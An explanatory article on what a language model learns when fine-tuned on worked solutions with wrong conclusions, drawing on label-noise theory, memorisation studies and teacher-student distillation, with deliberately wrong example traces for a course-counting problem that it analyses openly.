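# What a model learns from demonstrations whose conclusions are wrong

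## What a wrong demonstration contains and what can be learned from it

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, then usually train it further on examples of what they want it to do. To teach reasoning, they use worked solutions, each with a question, some lines of working and an answer. This further training, in which the model learns to predict the examples, is called supervised fine-tuning, and each example is called a demonstration.

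A few more terms recur throughout. The written steps of a demonstration, up to and including the final answer, are its trace, and the final answer is the trace's conclusion. The model in training is the student. The teacher is the model or person whose demonstrations the student trains on, nowadays usually another language model. The overseer is whoever supplies or approves the training signal, above all a human being who may be mistaken. (One person can be both teacher and overseer.)

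Developers normally try to keep wrong answers out of training data. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, rejection sampling, in which a teacher writes many traces, a checker compares each conclusion with the known answer, and only the matching traces go into the training set. If nobody knows the answer, or the overseer's own answer is wrong, the training set will also contain traces that a model or a person wrote in earnest but that reach a wrong conclusion. How much harm these traces do depends on what else is in them.

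### Five answers to one question

A school offers six courses: English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. A pupil has to pick four, including English and at least one mathematics course. How many programmes are possible? Since English is required, the pupil chooses three of the other five courses, which gives 10 combinations. One of those (History, Art, Latin) has no mathematics, so the answer is 9.

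*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes traces that Gemma 2, an open model from Google, generated for this question. The traces below that end in 15 and in 9 are condensed from that paper, and the other three are invented for illustration.

- *English takes one place. Choosing three of the other five gives 10. One of these has no mathematics. 10 − 1 = 8.*
- *With both Algebra and Geometry there are 3 programmes. With Algebra alone, choose two of History, Art and Latin: 6 ways. With Geometry alone, again 6. 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.*
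- *Choose the mathematics course first: 2 ways. Then choose two more from the four courses left: 6 ways. 2 × 6 = 12.*
- *"At least one" plainly means exactly one, since no school lets a pupil take two mathematics courses. Choose it: 2 ways. Choose two of History, Art and Latin: 3 ways. 2 × 3 = 6.*
- *With Algebra and Geometry there are 3 programmes. With Algebra and another mathematics course, 3. With Geometry and another mathematics course, 3. 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.*

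The trace ending in 8 is correct until its last subtraction. This is a local error, which leaves the other steps unchanged. The trace ending in 15 has a propagating error. The mistake comes early (two of three courses can be combined in 3 ways, not 6), and the next line and the total both build on it. Yu and colleagues give a starker example, a long product in which almost everything cancels. The teacher started the product one term too late, cancelled correctly from there, and got 503/2 instead of 502.

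The model may have reached the 6 in that second trace by making a slip in evaluating "two out of three", or it may have counted Art-then-Latin and Latin-then-Art as different choices, which gives exactly 6. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) bases its method on this kind of ambiguity, generating several lines of reasoning for one wrong answer and sorting them by the misconception behind each. The difference matters for training because a misconception about order is a systematic error that will recur on similar questions, while a slip is a random error that can't be predicted from the question and will look different in the next demonstration.

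The arithmetic in the trace ending in 12 is all correct, but the method is wrong because it counts each programme with both Algebra and Geometry twice, once with each as "the" mathematics course. There are three such programmes, so the correct count is 12 − 3 = 9. The trace ending in 6 uses a valid method given its premise, but it correctly answers a different question. It also uses the word "plainly", which a student could imitate as easily as the numbers.

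The trace that ends in 9 reaches the right total by luck. As worded, its second and third cases repeat the first, because the only other mathematics course is the one already named. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts right answers with faulty reasoning into six kinds, and this one would be a numerical coincidence (the paper's example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4). Rejection sampling would keep this trace and discard the other four, including the one that was sound until its last line.

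Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers by Gemma 2. Four of those with right answers had wrong reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, the corresponding counts were two and seven. Forty traces are too few to give reliable percentages, but they are enough to show that such mismatches are not flukes and that the conclusion is a poor summary of what a demonstration contains.

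All of these are honest mistakes. Experimenters also use corrupted traces, which they alter on purpose and which can be much stranger. The deliberately absurd solutions that Chandra and colleagues had a model write belong in the same class. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3, but the solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26. Hardly anyone would make that mistake honestly, so results from such traces may not carry over to wrong-ending traces.

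### The fine-tuning loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters, written θ, so as to make a number called the loss smaller. For a question *x* and a demonstration whose tokens are *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how improbable the next token was under the student model, given the question and the earlier tokens of the demonstration. A token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't take into account whether the demonstration is true, and it scores the conclusion's tokens the same way as the rest.

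The conclusion is also very short. Yu and colleagues used three collections of traces that averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. If a conclusion takes five tokens, it makes up a little over 1% of an average trace in the first collection and about 0.06% in the last. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, see this as a defect because people ultimately judge the answer, so they add a second stage of training in which only the answer tokens count towards the loss. This is sensible if the answers are right, but with traces that end in wrong answers it would concentrate the training on the one part that is certainly wrong.

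Tokens with equal weight in the sum can still differ in how much they influence the student. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the student's score for a token. For a token in the demonstration, the gradient is the student's probability minus one, so a token the student already expected has little effect. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, examined traces with right answers and found that about 55% of tokens were already expected in this sense, with a loss below 0.1 before training. The high losses fell mostly on words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps", "Check" and "Thus".

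In the course question, a student that can add already predicts 15 after "3 + 6 + 6 =", so it learns almost nothing from that trace's wrong conclusion. The part it doesn't predict is the first 6, earlier in the trace. In the trace ending in 8, the student doesn't predict the conclusion itself, because it expects 9 after "10 − 1 =". So the strongest push towards error comes where the trace departs from what the student would have written, which may or may not be the conclusion.

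### What a student could take from them

From the same handful of traces a student might learn several quite different things.

| Possible lesson | In the course question | Measurement that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers themselves | Replying "12" to this very question | True accuracy on the training problems |
| Valid single steps | Three of five courses can go together in 10 ways | Validity of the steps on new problems |
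| Habits | Splitting by case; counting everything and subtracting; checking the total | Accuracy on new problems, plus a count of how often the habit appears |
| Format and length | Writing out the working, stating one answer, stopping | Share of replies with a readable answer; length of replies |
| The teacher's characteristic mistakes | Multiplying choices that overlap | Agreement with the teacher where the teacher is wrong |
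| A general disposition to be wrong | Wrong answers to questions that have nothing to do with counting | Accuracy on unrelated problems, with errors that do not match the teacher's |

Researchers disagree about which of these contributes most to what a model learns, even when the demonstrations are correct. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes some studies in which fine-tuning seems to teach mainly the outward form of reasoning and others in which students learn to solve problems they could not solve before. Habits certainly transfer, including bad ones. Li and colleagues found that students picked up one teacher's tendency to keep branching into new ideas without following them through, even though every trace in the training set had the right answer.

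Measuring true accuracy on the training problems means giving the student model the same questions again and marking its answers against the correct ones, not the ones in the demonstrations. A student that had memorised the demonstrations would repeat their wrong answers and be marked wrong. When Yu and colleagues ran this check, scores rose. A fall could mean either that the student had memorised particular wrong answers or that it had become worse at everything. Counting how often its wrong answers match those in the demonstrations distinguishes the two.

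Agreement with the teacher is a measure from work on weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable student trains on the labels of a less capable teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defines it as the share of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer, and computes it separately for the questions the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. The second figure counts copied errors, but it can also include errors the student did not copy. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that errs where its teacher errs always agrees with it. On an open question like the one about courses, a match on 12 is better evidence of copying, but 12 is a natural mistake that the student may have been making before training. The figure therefore means little without the same figure for the student before training, or for a copy of the student trained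 on something else.

Planting a mistake in the teacher makes it possible to tell whether a student inherited it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, which the students almost never did by themselves. Any early endings that appeared after training could therefore be attributed to the teacher, and students fine-tuned on the teacher's outputs made the mistake about as often as the teacher did. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and can hide a mistake that a student makes one time in five. In one family of models, the inherited mistake showed up only when outputs were sampled.

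Checking the steps means reading the traces that the student writes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) contains a checklist for a model that grades these steps. It covers guessing, skipped steps, errors of logic or arithmetic and misused theorems, and the grader has to identify the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is right. Checking the steps is the most informative of the measurements and probably the least reliable, because somebody has to judge each step. The trace ending in 12 would be a fair test for any such grader, since all its arithmetic is correct.

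### Why accuracy on new problems is not enough

Most studies report accuracy on new problems, which is reasonable because model users care about it. But this single number combines the effects of all six lessons, which can offset one another.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 new counting problems right before training, and that 20 of the 100 involve overlapping choices, where multiplying the choices double counts and gives a wrong answer. One copy of the model trains on demonstrations from which it learns only to finish its working and state an answer. It gets 15 more problems right, for a total of 55. Another copy trains on demonstrations from which it learns to split problems into cases, which gains it 25, and also to double count, which loses it 10 that it used to get right. It also scores 55, but it now gives the teacher's wrong number on at least 10 of the 20 problems where double counting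 matters, which the accuracy score doesn't reveal. The second copy would look clearly better than the first on a test without overlapping choices, and clearly worse on a test where every problem had them.

Format alone can account for much of a model's improvement on a test. Chandra and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Without any additional training, the model scored 4% when given only the question and 39% when four worked examples came first. Four examples can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. A fine-tuned student model that gains the same 35 points may therefore have learned little more than how to lay out an answer, which traces with wrong conclusions teach just as well as traces with correct ones.

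A model can become more accurate by learning from a teacher and still inherit some of the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports on small "student" models that learned from large "teacher" models to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. Learning from a teacher removed many more mistakes than it added. But on a group of jets that a student trained without a teacher classified better than the teacher did, the training pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

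The teacher's accuracy is also a poor guide to what the student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with simple linear students and two sets of teachers, each with an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent.

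## Random errors: why they tend to average out

A mistake that takes a different form each time gives a student very little to learn. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out why long before language models existed, for a simpler case than a worked solution. In their setting each question has one label from a fixed list, and some of the labels in the training data are wrong. A label can stand for the conclusion of a trace, such as 9 for the number of programmes. (Mistakes in the steps before the conclusion don't fit this setting so neatly.)

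### From coin flips to an adversary

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. Inspectors search every traveller and report whether that person was smuggling. Each report is wrong with a fixed probability η, called the noise rate, and errors are independent of one another and of the traveller's appearance and guilt. With more than two labels, the equivalent is symmetric noise, where a label is wrong with probability η and all the wrong labels are equally likely.

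Under class-dependent noise, the error rate varies with the true label. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies the two-label case, where positives and negatives each have their own error rate. For example, inspectors might miss 40% of smugglers but never accuse an innocent traveller. With more labels, a table called the noise matrix gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. If annotators often mistake a handwritten 7 for a 1, the matrix has a large entry for true label 7 and recorded label 1.

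Massart noise goes further and lets the error rate differ from question to question, as long as it stays under a ceiling below one half. Hard questions can be noisier than easy ones, but the right label is always more likely than the wrong one. According to *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020), researchers understand well how much data a learner needs. Finding an efficient algorithm is harder. Halfspaces are rules that divide the inputs along a flat boundary. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for learning them under this noise with any distribution of inputs, about thirty years after the question was first posed. The algorithm only guarantees an error rate close to the ceiling, not close to zero.

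In the worst case, an adversary picks the errors. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li about these malicious errors. For most kinds of rule, no algorithm can succeed if the adversary controls a share of the examples as large as the error rate the learner is aiming for. A learner that aims for 95% accuracy can cope with random errors in 40% of its examples, given enough data, but not with malicious errors in 5%.

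### Why the true label stays ahead

Take a question with K possible labels, one of them right. Under symmetric noise the right label turns up with probability 1 − η, and the K − 1 wrong labels share the remaining η equally. The right label is therefore the most probable one as long as

$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The limit is 50% for two labels, 90% for ten, and 99.9% for a thousand. When there are many possible labels, incorrectly labeled examples can far outnumber correct ones, because each wrong label gets only a small part of the total.

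The argument also covers questions that are ambiguous even without noise. Suppose label *k* is truly correct with probability *p*ₖ. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, work out the probability *q*ₖ of seeing that label in the noisy data:

$$q_k = \left(1-\frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right)p_k + \frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

The factor in brackets is positive below the same limit. Noise then moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the most probable label stays the same.

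Symmetric noise is the only kind that has this property for every possible problem, as Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove. But they also prove that much less is enough when every question has one definite answer, as in most mathematics exercises. Then the right label only has to be more common than each wrong one, question by question. If 40% of the demonstrations for the course question end in 9, 30% end in 12 and the rest are scattered, then 9 leads even though most of the conclusions are wrong. (If the 12s outnumbered the 9s, a student that fitted the data would answer 12.)

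Class-dependent noise lowers the limit. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) find that the limit depends on how many wrong labels the errors are spread over. If all the errors for a given true label use the same wrong label, the limit is 50%, however many labels there are.

On ambiguous questions, uneven error rates can do damage well below that level. Take the inspectors who miss 40% of smugglers, and suppose that 80% of travellers of a certain type are smugglers. Only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of that type will be labelled "smuggler" in the data, so an official who goes by the more common label will let them through. Natarajan and colleagues show that moving the cut-off fixes this. With these error rates, the official should stop travellers of any type that is labelled "smuggler" more than 30% of the time.

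### What noise costs in data

The correct label can lead on average and still lose in a small sample. Suppose *n* people label the same yes-or-no question, each wrong with probability η. The correct label should lead by about *n*(1 − 2η) votes, while chance moves the result up or down by roughly √*n*. The lead is clear only when it is well above √*n*, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². This formula gives 6.25 times as many labels at η = 0.3 as at η = 0, and 100 times as many at η = 0.45.

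Angluin and Laird's analysis leads to the same factor for whole rules. A rule that is wrong on a share *d* of the inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

$$d(1-\eta)+(1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at the noise rate η. At η = 0.45, a perfect rule disagrees with 45% of the labels and a rule that is wrong one time in ten disagrees with 46%, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. The learner doesn't have to know η in advance, since the lowest disagreement rate any rule achieves is a good estimate of it. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be very hard, though. Angluin and Laird prove that it is NP-complete even for a simple class of rules, which means nobody knows a method that stays feasible as the problem grows.

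### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much random label noise image classifiers can tolerate. Earlier experimenters had usually replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct examples and added randomly labelled ones.

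The most extreme experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels, about 11 are right (10.9%) and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10 (9.9%). A network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of clean test images correctly, while a perceptron, a much simpler model, managed about 40%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a large network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, the true class was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time with five random labels per clean one.

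The experimenters mostly reused the same images, so a typical image of a digit appeared about a hundred times with random labels and once with a guaranteed correct one. A vote among the labels of that one image would usually go wrong, because the correct digit would get about 11 votes on average and each other digit about 10, a lead much smaller than the chance variation in the counts. The averaging has to happen across images: all the 4s look somewhat alike, and a network that treats them alike in effect pools their labels. If errors also average out in reasoning, a student must pool what it learns from different problems that call for the same method, since a training set rarely contains hundreds of independent solutions to one problem.

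The amount of data needed grew roughly as the theory predicts. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of about 23. The true label's lead over each wrong one fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so if the data needed scales with the inverse square of that lead, the total should grow by a factor of about 21.

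Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to the way the training algorithm averages gradients over a batch of examples before each step. Gradients from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from the slight surplus of correct labels consistently point the same way. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust to noise. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as they raised the noise.

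With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they also made the noise less even by favouring the digits that a network most easily confuses with the true one. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, then fell. Favouring randomly chosen digits did slightly more harm than favouring confusable ones.

Forum users have since argued over what these results imply for learning from human overseers. Two features of the experiment's design matter to that argument. First, the wrong label could depend on the true digit but not on the particular image, so an unusually written 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. Second, the noisy examples were added to a fixed set of correct ones, and for the same total number of examples, clean labels always did better.

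Priebe and colleagues later proved this for symmetric noise. A learning method is consistent if its estimated probabilities approach the real ones as the data grow, and other mathematicians had already shown that certain deep networks are consistent. Trained on noisy labels, such a network approaches the noisy probabilities. Symmetric noise keeps the classes in the same order of probability, so the network's top label ends up being the best one. In the researchers' simulations, accuracy declined very slowly as the share of wrong labels rose toward the limit, which is 90% for ten classes. When every wrong label was the next class along (3 for 2, 4 for 3), the limit was 50%. The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't show how much data is enough.

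### Sampling and taking the most probable answer

So far the student has always given its most probable label, but language models often sample their answers instead. The fine-tuning loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the demonstrations. If 70% of conclusions on some type of question are right and the rest are scattered among different wrong answers, a well-fitted student gives the right answer a probability of about 70%. It will be wrong about 30% of the time, like its teacher, if it samples from those probabilities, but right every time if it always picks the most probable answer.

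Temperature moves a model between these two behaviours. Sampling at temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.7 and three wrong ones have 0.1 each. At τ = 1 these probabilities stay the same. The right answer's probability rises to 0.94 at τ = 0.5 and 0.999 at τ = 0.25. Greedy decoding is the limit as τ goes to zero.

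Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this to explain how a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They imagine several experts, with a random one answering each question, and a student that fits the resulting data perfectly. Sampled at τ = 1, the student can't beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At low temperature it can. The simplest case is a single expert who gives the best answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an answer at random. The best answer then has probability 1 − ρ + ρ/K and every other answer ρ/K, so a student at a low enough temperature beats this expert for any ρ between 0 and 1. (The expert's error rate is ρ(K − 1)/K, so this is the earlier limit again.)

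To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the players it was trained on. Most of the gain came from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

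A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The paper suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, while a 1500-rated player differs from stronger players in more than random slips. In support, it reports that the higher-rated group's moves varied less in common positions. This is suggestive, but there were only three models, and the paper presents the result as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find ideas no expert would have had.

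When a model learns from several experts, their errors must also be uncorrelated to average out. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. Each expert knew only a fraction of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1.

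Each of these experts made the same errors every time, so a student of one expert alone would have had nothing to average. The errors counted as random only because different experts had different false beliefs. For any one fact, about twenty experts agreed on the truth and the other eighty were scattered across different wrong answers. A developer who takes all the demonstrations from one teacher model loses this kind of averaging and has only the variation between that model's own attempts. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes a majority vote unreliable.

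### Where averaging fails

Averaging most often fails because there is too little data. At a noise rate of 45%, the student needs a hundred times as many examples as would be ample with clean labels. Staying below the limit of 50% or 90% does not make up for the shortage.

A student can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats and trained a network until it fitted every training label. The network then classified about 30% of new dogs as cats. Averaging should have removed this error, because 30% is well below the 50% limit. The network behaved as if it copied the label of one similar dog rather than taking a vote among many. Lowering the temperature doesn't correct this kind of error, because the wrong label is the network's top answer and not a random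 draw.

The timing of memorisation is less settled. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong sums. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled training examples, although it had never seen their correct sums. It started to reproduce the wrong labels only after step 5,000. By the end of training it had memorised nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new additions. When the researchers read out the network's intermediate answers, they found the correct digit about half the time in a middle layer, before a later layer replaced it with the memorised one.

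This pattern favours stopping training early, as many researchers recommend. But in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that small networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones. The networks were learning to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, with up to 80% of the training labels random. The same happened with MNIST digits. Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set and a mislabelled example can contribute a larger gradient than a correct one.

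It is hard to tell from either study which order applies to fine-tuning, since both trained networks from scratch. A fine-tuned student has usually learned much of the rule already, like Du and colleagues' model at step 4,000. But such a student also assigns low probability to the wrong labels, so they produce the largest gradients. Those gradients should mostly cancel on the first pass through the examples, but they stop cancelling if the student trains repeatedly on the same examples and has enough capacity to memorize each one.

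With 80% noise, the true remainder in Liu and Lu's data has 20% of the probability and each of the 112 wrong ones has about 0.7%, so the true remainder is by far the most likely label. Yet the networks answered new additions poorly, even though they had learned the rule. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave-like component of each neuron's weights, because the known solution to this problem has that form, and the stripped-down network was almost perfectly accurate. A more general method, which did not rely on knowing the solution, recovered less. So noise may leave a skill intact inside a student and still spoil its answers, and a developer who doesn't already know the rule can't easily recover it.

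Starting from a pretrained model offers some protection. Zhu and colleagues compared an image network trained from start to finish on noisy labels with a simple linear classifier that used features another network had learned without those labels. As noise increased, the full network got worse, but the linear classifier hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning falls between the two because it starts from good features but can alter them.

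Averaging also breaks down when the noise is concentrated in one region of the inputs. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, *a* and *b*, both truly positive. Input *a* makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while *b* makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. Overall, fewer than half of the labels are wrong (49.2%). But a rule that calls *a* negative and *b* positive disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, so it fits the data better than the true rule does, and more data would only make this clearer.

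Oyen and colleagues looked for the most damaging pattern of this kind. They generated points in ten classes and mislabeled mainly points deep inside a class, where the correct label should be most obvious, always using the most plausible wrong class. A neural network lost significant accuracy when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. With evenly spread noise, the same kind of network stayed accurate until close to 90% of labels were wrong.

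The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the errors do. Zhu and colleagues propose measuring relative signal strength for each input, which compares how clearly the noisy labels favour the right answer with how clearly clean labels would. It is zero wherever a wrong label is the most common. If a share ε of the inputs has little or no signal and there are K classes, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below about ε(K − 1)/K. That share can be small even when there are many errors. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that the signal was zero for at most 4% of images, and their linear classifier got 95.7% of test images right.

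### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows the noise rates, it's possible to change the loss so that it comes out right on average. For two labels, +1 and −1, let ρ₊₁ and ρ₋₁ be the probabilities that each one flips. Natarajan and colleagues replace the loss ℓ(*t*, *y*) for prediction *t* and recorded label *y* with

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

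In an example where both error rates are 0.3, a prediction has loss *a* against the true label and *b* against the false one. With probability 0.7 the data contain the true label, and the corrected loss is (0.7*a* − 0.3*b*)/0.4. With probability 0.3 they contain the false label, and the corrected loss is (0.7*b* − 0.3*a*)/0.4. The *b* terms cancel in the average, which is exactly *a*. Methods of this family reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of labels wrong.

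Even with the correction, noise increases the number of examples needed. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies the chance variation in the loss 2.5 times, and offsetting that takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as many examples, the same factor as before.

For more than two labels, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the noise matrix. Researchers call this backward correction. Forward correction leaves the loss unchanged and instead multiplies the student's predicted probabilities by the noise matrix. Training then compares the noisy labels with a prediction of noisy labels, so the student's own probabilities can match the clean ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) reports that forward correction often works better, probably because inverting the matrix can produce coefficients of very different sizes.

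Both versions need the matrix, which the developer has to estimate. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a common approach, which is to train a network on the noisy labels without any correction and estimate the matrix from its output probabilities. The estimate is then only as good as that network. The number of values to estimate also grows quickly, from 90 for ten classes to 9,900 for a hundred. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes with 500 images each, having to estimate the matrix under heavy noise removed most of the benefit of the correction.

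Worked solutions make this even harder. The conclusion could be any number, and a teacher who writes 12 instead of 9 on the course question gives no information about their errors on a question about trains whose answer is also 9. The developer would need a separate matrix for each question, or at least for each type of question. To fill it in, they would have to find out how often the teacher gets that type wrong, which requires knowing the right answers to a fair number of those questions.

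## Systematic errors: what the student inherits

Suppose a teacher habitually multiplies choices that overlap. On the question about school courses, 70% of its demonstrations end in 12, 20% end in 9 (the right answer) and 10% end in 10. The teacher makes the same mistake about menus, committees and bus routes. Averaging over demonstrations protects a student from random errors, but here it pushes the student toward the wrong answer, because that answer is the most common.

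### When the most common label is wrong

An error is systematic, in the strict sense, when the most probable label for some kind of question is wrong. Write *q*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the teacher gives label *y* to question *x*, and *p*(*y*|*x*) for the student's probability. Over many demonstrations, the student's average loss on that question is

$$-\sum_y q(y|x)\log p(y|x) \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

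The first term, the entropy of the teacher's labels, doesn't depend on the student. The second is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the best predictor of these labels answers 12 with probability 70%. More data make the estimate of that 70% more precise but don't move it towards the truth.

Training reduces accuracy even in a student that starts out more accurate than the demonstrations. If the student starts with 70% on the correct answer, 9, and 20% on the wrong answer, 12, its average loss on the conclusion is about 0.63 higher than it would be with the two figures swapped, and fine-tuning lowers the loss by swapping them. A low temperature then makes the error more likely. At τ = 0.5, the probability of answering 12 rises from 70% to 91%.

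Majority votes behave in the same way. Say three overseers answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If the question is misleading and each of three overseers independently has only a 20% chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right is 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104. With eleven overseers, the majority is right 98.8% of the time if each overseer is right 80% of the time, but only 1.2% of the time if each is right 20% of the time.

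Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 90% of the questions in a set are of the easier kind and 10% are misleading. One overseer is then right 74% of the time, a majority of three 82%, and a very large panel close to 90%. Overall accuracy rises as the panel grows, even as the panel's answers to the misleading questions become almost uniformly wrong.

### What the labels cannot reveal

It would help to know which questions are misleading, but we can't identify them from how often the overseers agree. Two overseers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on both the easier questions and the misleading ones.

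Li and Cai put the problem in general form. Let *f* be the true answer as a function of the question, and let teacher *j* give the labels *g*ⱼ = *f* + *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ is that teacher's error. Now take any function *h*, add it to the truth and subtract it from every teacher's error:

$$g_j = f + e_j = (f+h) + (e_j-h)$$

If three overseers answer 12, 12 and 11, the correct answer could be 9, with errors of 3, 3 and 2, or it could just as well be 12, with errors of 0, 0 and −1. The labels are the same in both cases, so comparing the overseers can show how their errors differ but not whether they all share an error.

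In one of Li and Cai's examples, every question consists of three coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and the student sees only the first two. Two possible truths, one the exact negative of the other, are compatible with everything the teachers output. Under one of them, a student trained on the first teacher's labels has a squared error of 4.25, worse than the teacher's 3.25. Under the other, the student's error is 8.25, better than the teacher's 11.25. A developer without any true answers therefore can't tell whether training on this teacher will help or hurt, no matter how many questions the teacher labels.

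A developer who knows exactly how the teachers arrived at their labels (for instance, that each teacher is a least-squares fit to the truth on known features) can recover part of the truth from those labels. Nobody has equations like that for how a human overseer or a language model produces labels.

### Inherited and filtered error

The best predictor of the labels copies the teacher's systematic errors, but a real student may be unable to learn that predictor. Imagine a teacher who marks essays on their content but also, without noticing, adds marks for neat handwriting. One student model reads typed transcripts, so it can't see the handwriting. If neatness is unrelated to content, the teacher's error is effectively random for this student, which gets closest to the teacher's marks by marking the content properly. Another student model reads scans of the handwritten pages and learns to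 reward neatness.

Linear students make this exact. Such a student has a fixed set of features, and its output is a weighted sum of them. Training picks the weights with the smallest average squared difference from the teacher's labels. Geometrically, this drops a perpendicular from the teacher's function onto the space of functions the student can represent. The teacher's error splits into two parts at right angles, *e* = *e*_in + *e*_out, where *e*_in lies inside that space and *e*_out outside it. Writing ‖·‖² for the average square over all questions, and with plenty of labelled questions,

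$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

A student trained on perfect labels may still have some error, *A*, because it may be unable to represent part of the truth. The student inherits *e*_in in full and filters out *e*_out, so it has a lower error than its teacher when ‖*e*_out‖² is larger than *A*.

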